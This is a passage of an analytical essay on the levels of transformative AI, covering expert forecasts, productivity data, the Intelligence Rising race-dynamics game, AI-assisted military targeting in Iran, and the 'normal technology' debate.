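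The panel's question also doesn't require the change to be irreversible. Silver wrote that Level 9 inventions "unalterably" changed history, but the version that panellists saw mentions only "altering the course of human history". A huge change that governments later undid could still count if it was in force at the end of 2040. "Net impact" is also ambiguous, and some panellists may have subtracted harms from benefits. They might give a low score to AI that cured most diseases but also caused a devastating war, whereas it would get a high one in the paper's scheme.

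The blogger thezvi doubts that AI could stay at Level 9 for long. He argued in 2024 that something like Level 8 was already assured even without major improvements, and that any substantial advance beyond it would probably lead to AI smarter than humans, and so to Level 10. The experts gave Level 9 more than twice the probability of Level 10. They disagree with him partly because they were forecasting for 2040, when AI could be passing through Level 9. The rest of the disagreement depends on whether AI smarter than humans would quickly overcome the obstacles that sceptical panellists emphasised, such as shortages of energy and chips and the time institutions need to change.

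### Productivity as the measure

A definition based on economic statistics can avoid this subjectivity. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal defined transformative AI as AI that enables a sustained rise in productivity growth to at least three to five times the historical average. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone called a pervasive increase in productivity, or "productivity bonus", a key indicator of the middle level, but they gave no figure.

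American productivity growth is far below the 2025 threshold. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In March 2026, the bureau calculated average growth of 2.2% a year for the current business cycle. Three to five times that average would be 6.6% to 11% a year, enough to double output per hour every seven to eleven years instead of every 32. These figures are only a rough guide, because Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used total factor productivity, which also accounts for capital and usually grows more slowly than output per hour.

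Single quarters are a poor test because productivity growth varies so much between them. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annualised rate that looks like an acceleration from the previous quarter, for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave a preliminary figure of 1.4%, but the rate in the third quarter of 2025 was 5.2%. A forecaster free to pick the quarter could find support for almost any view, which is why the word "sustained" matters in the definition.

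AI could raise productivity growth and still fall far short of a threefold rise. Information technology added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1995 and 2005. The same addition today would bring growth to 2.8%, less than half the minimum needed to meet the 2025 threshold. That threshold is therefore much closer to the paper's top level than to its middle one, though it includes no test of breadth or irreversibility. Productivity figures would also be of little help with the narrow level, because a government could use AI to make itself almost impossible to remove without visibly affecting output per hour.

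The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a more general objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that, for people trying to reduce the risks from AI, the important date is when they can no longer influence the outcome, which could come before economic growth accelerates. For example, a company might use AI to build much more powerful AI within a few months, before other firms had reorganised around either system. The objection is convincing when output statistics are used as a warning, but weaker when they are used to find out afterwards whether AI raised living standards, since a delay of some years then does little harm.

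### How the paper's own expectations have fared

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it plausible that transformative AI, the middle level, would arise within a decade, or by about 2032. They cited Grace's survey, but it supports this indirectly at best, because its questions were about human-level machines and the automation of all jobs, a much higher bar than an impact like electricity's.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested two technical routes. One was offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from stored data instead of by trial and error. A hospital's records, for example, might train a system to choose treatments without experimenting on patients. The main difficulty is that such a system can overrate actions that rarely appear in the records. They pointed to newer methods, such as conservative Q-learning, which lowers its estimates for unfamiliar actions.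 The other route was to keep enlarging language models until people could direct computers in ordinary language. They thought AI researchers would probably find this second route more plausible.

Language models have proved to be a much more important route. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. When the panel's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. Reinforcement learning has contributed a great deal to such systems, but mostly by rewarding models for solving the problems they attempt rather than by the offline method.

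For the top level, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone imagined language interfaces joined to powerful decision-making systems, which together could replace the majority of current jobs. Today's AI agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and carry out long series of steps, fit the technical part of that description well. But in 2025 the median expert on the panel still expected the number of American white-collar jobs to grow, by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030. That is well below the 6.8% implied by the recent trend, though it is not the replacement of most workers.

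Their other path to the top level was AI that automates substantial parts of science. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The figure for 2040 was 60%. Solving one would show what AI can do in mathematics, but the paper's scenario requires science as a whole to speed up on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. The panel's question about medicines is closer to a measure of impact. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 25% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040.

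Whether the middle level has arrived depends on whether one means the technology's potential, its deployment or its effect on productivity. The definition requires only potential, and there is a good case that existing language models already meet it. Deployment is less advanced. By one estimate, people used generative AI in about 4% of American work hours in November 2024, and the panel's median forecast for 2030 was 18%. The productivity gains have not yet appeared in official figures. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allowed for such a delay, which is common with general-purpose technologies. Ordinary growth in 2026 therefore doesn't refute their forecast, but if growth is still ordinary in 2032, they could defend it only as a forecast about potential.

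## Governance: a strategy game, warning signs and the choice of policy

Governments have to choose AI policies before anyone knows which level AI will reach. They can practise with Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which states and technology companies compete to develop radically transformative AI. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge conceived the game, and Gruetzemacher helped to design it. The web page for CSER's game uses the 2022 paper's wording to define radically transformative AI, including the clause about reversing trends.

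### How the game works

A session usually has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. The players form four teams. Two play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, every team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything from a treaty to a cyberattack, and decides how to use its AI research capacity. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then works out the results, often by rolling dice.

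Research follows a "technology tree", in which teams must develop earlier technologies before later ones. The online version has two lanes, one for language and world-modelling and one for reinforcement learning, much like the two technical routes that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested in 2022. Two systems at the fourth and last level count as radically transformative AI. One is artificial general intelligence, which in the game means an AI agent that pursues goals, and the other is a broad collection of AI services. Play typically continues until radically transformative AI emerges, often after ten to fourteen simulated years, and a dice roll usually helps decide how the story ends.

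The paper bases the label on a technology's possible effects, but the game uses it as the name of the most advanced technology and builds the effects into the rules. The game's designers have also described it as AI "rivalling or exceeding human-level intelligence", a comparison with humans that the paper was meant to avoid.

### What the facilitators observed

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Three facilitators separately listed what they had learned from running the games. A fourth researcher, who had not run any of them, then led a session to group their answers.

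They found that trouble starts well before the top level. In one example, global stability begins at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because nobody deals with the problems AI causes or because the United States and China act against each other. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were pursuing large-scale automation of jobs. Governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes lost interest later.

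More than one team often develops radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each team then rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to make the story end badly. A second team that develops it therefore adds risk even if it is as careful as the first. For example, if each system had an 80% chance of being safe and the rolls were independent, two systems would both be safe 64% of the time, and three would all be safe about 51% of the time.

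Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare. When players reached one, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually defected. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Games went better when players coordinated or paused development before the most advanced systems existed.

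These reflections come from the people who designed and ran the game, and they had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from groups already interested in AI strategy and its risks. Some findings also follow from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so we should expect governments to fall behind. A game with victory conditions and a last turn may also encourage gambles that a real government would avoid because it has to live with the consequences.

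Some evidence supports role-play as a forecasting method. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much more accurately than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Researchers could check those predictions against what happened, which nobody can yet do for a race to radically transformative AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) therefore went too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. The game can expose a weakness in a plan, such as a treaty that nobody can verify, but it can't show how likely real states are to break it.

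### Do the lower levels come first?

The 2022 paper leaves open whether AI will cause smaller changes before radical ones. The game can't help answer this, because teams have to climb the technology tree in order. In their 2019 draft, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named four ways the top level might arrive. In a "radical shift", it arrives without a lesser transformation first, perhaps because a secret research programme suddenly deploys a single new idea. In a rapid, accelerated or incremental shift, change at the middle level comes first. They thought a radical shift very unlikely and complained that many AI policy researchers had concentrated on it. By 2022 they were less definite, calling the question underexplored and recommending preparation for various scenarios.

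If middle-level change comes first, a government can tie its plans to events it can observe. For example, it might commit to expanding unemployment insurance once AI has displaced a certain share of office workers, and use its experience of regulating weaker systems to write rules for stronger ones. If the top level could arrive without warning, the government could not count on those signals. It would have to rely on tests inside AI companies before release, and on treaties and emergency powers arranged in advance.

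Warnings could also come too close together to help much. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), labour and education policies can follow AI's measurable effects on the economy, which leaves more time to adjust. But sufficiently capable AI might help speed up its own deployment, so decision-makers should not assume that the gaps between capability, deployment and effects will be as long as they were for earlier technologies such as electricity, which took four decades to transform American factories.

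*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human level, suggests that this development may be better described as a series of transformative changes than as one great step. Each change could serve as a warning of the next. However, the suggestion rests on the possibility that AI progress will keep accelerating, in which case society would have less time to respond to each warning than to the one before.

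Early choices also limit later ones, and players of Intelligence Rising mostly failed to take this into account. A government that depends on one company for its hospitals, tax office and army will find it harder to restrain that company as the top level approaches. Even someone who cares only about radically transformative AI therefore has a reason to pay attention to the middle level.

### The narrow level: military targeting in 2026

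The American military's use of AI to choose targets in Iran is a good current test of the narrow level. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it also helps commanders rank targets and choose weapons, and can produce new target lists after an attack. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had cited a protest by Google employees against an earlier stage of the project as a sign that AI researchers were beginning to take the harms of their work seriously.

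The clearest change is in speed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor, reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The White House counted more than 13,000 American strikes in 38 days. These totals don't show how many targets the military could have struck without Maven. The speed also didn't bring victory, since Iran was still attacking American forces in the region almost nine months later.

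The United States could go back to the eight or nine separate systems that Maven replaced, but every operation would take longer. So far it has done the opposite. After Anthropic, whose Claude model had been part of Maven, refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon barred the company and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* describes an order for every branch of the armed forces to adopt Maven by September 2026. If one country gave up the technology, others would still know how to build it, as with nuclear weapons. A worldwide ban might be even harder to enforce than a nuclear one, because software is harder for inspectors to find than a missile silo.

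There is therefore a good case that AI targeting is narrowly transformative. But a defence ministry would want more information than the label provides, because AI targeting can qualify before anyone knows whether it wins wars or kills fewer civilians.

Evidence on civilian deaths is especially poor. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab. Klare puts the deaths at over 170, most of them children, while the headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) gives 123 schoolchildren. Accounts of AI's part in the strike also conflict. Semafor's sources blamed people. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still did not show the school, and that the site had reached an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. IBTimes UK reports that an unreleased Pentagon review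 listed reliance on Maven as a contributing factor, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The Associated Press (2026) noted that the Pentagon had still not formally released any findings more than 120 days after the strike.

The accuracy figures are also inconclusive. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts identified 84%. Those data are older than the system used in Iran, and they measure object recognition, whereas the main problem in Minab seems to have been an old record of what a building was for. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Such harm increased there after the AI was introduced, but the increase alone does not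 show that AI caused it.

The military has responded to Minab partly by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command, which ran the campaign, tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps will flag similar mistakes. They may well be right, because software is good at detecting discrepancies between records. But each added check would make the military more dependent on AI and its adoption of AI harder to undo.

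### What the irreversibility test leaves out

The deaths in Minab are permanent, although the military could have corrected its maps the next day. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test concerns the path of society as a whole, so a harm can be irreversible for its victims and still not count. In a footnote, they exclude algorithmic bias because they consider it reversible. A bank can retrain or withdraw software that unfairly rejects applicants from one ethnic group, but a family that could not buy a house in the meantime does not get those years back.

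This exclusion makes sense for classifying historical change, but it would be a poor rule for deciding what a government should work on. Working on a reversible harm may be the best use of an official's time because action can still end the harm. Under the test, a change also counts as reversible if any motivated group could undo it, even if no group will. Bias, for example, could last for decades because the people able to correct it have little reason to do so.

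Waiting for a problem to become irreversible can also mean waiting too long. Suppose most banks buy credit scores from the same biased model, and developers then train later models on the resulting loan records. Regulators could have fixed the first model fairly easily, but they might struggle to trace the bias through everything built on it. Gruetzemacher has taken a broader view in practice. He and his co-authors on the game study list unfair outcomes, disinformation and existential risks among the societal-scale risks that governments need to hear about.

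### AI as "normal technology"

The levels can clear up part of a well-known dispute. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against treating AI as a separate species or a superintelligence in the making. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, though many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant. In Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI could be transformative, while many of their opponents were predicting radically transformative AI. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan say this more plainly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), where they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

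However, much of the disagreement is about speed, and the definitions of the levels set no time limit. Kapoor and his co-authors think the speed of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. If AI caused a change as large as the industrial revolution over a century, it would be radically transformative but could still be normal in their sense.

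Whether people keep control of AI is a separate question from how much it transforms society. They might lose control of an AI system before it had changed the economy much, or keep control throughout a change as large as the invention of farming. Kapoor and his co-authors recommend institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Someone who expects people to lose control of AI within a few years will probably want limits on its development instead. Both could expect AI to reach the same level eventually and still want different laws.

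*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* proposes tests for telling normal progress from a rupture. By these tests, progress is normal as long as simple scaling models still predict AI's performance and computing power, energy and data still limit it. But steady, predictable growth could make AI radically transformative, so the forecasting test is better at detecting surprises than at measuring the size of a change.

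*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) treats such debates more as subjective, philosophical disagreements about how technological change works than as disputes over the technologies themselves. If that is right, shared labels would help the two sides state their disagreement but not resolve it. The argument probably goes a little too far, because the two sides disagree partly about things that can be observed, such as how quickly hospitals, courts and firms adopt existing systems.

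### Is the middle level still neglected, and who uses the labels?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote in 2022 that the middle level was particularly neglected, because most discussion concerned either AI's immediate effects or human-level and superintelligent machines. The middle level is no longer neglected in economics. Baily and colleagues in 2025 and *AI and the Economy* in 2026 examined AI as a general-purpose technology, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel directly about an impact as large as electricity's. The debate over whether AI is a normal technology has also drawn much attention to the middle level.

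The claim is better supported for preparation outside economics. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought preparing for effects on politics, power and daily life was at least as important as preparing for productivity gains. Yet Coefficient Giving limited its request for AI governance proposals to work relevant to global catastrophic risks, and Intelligence Rising is built around the top level. These are only two examples, and a proper test would count the research papers, grants and government staff devoted to each level of AI, before 2022 and since.

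The labels have not spread very far. "Radically transformative AI" has probably spread most through the game, whose players have included groups from AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities. Axios used the phrase only when quoting the game's developers. BlueDot uses the labels in its AI safety courses, which is the clearest sign of uptake beyond the authors' own circle. Convergence Analysis borrowed only the middle definition. Other writers draw similar distinctions in their own words, as *Three Lenses* does with "normal science" and "singularity".
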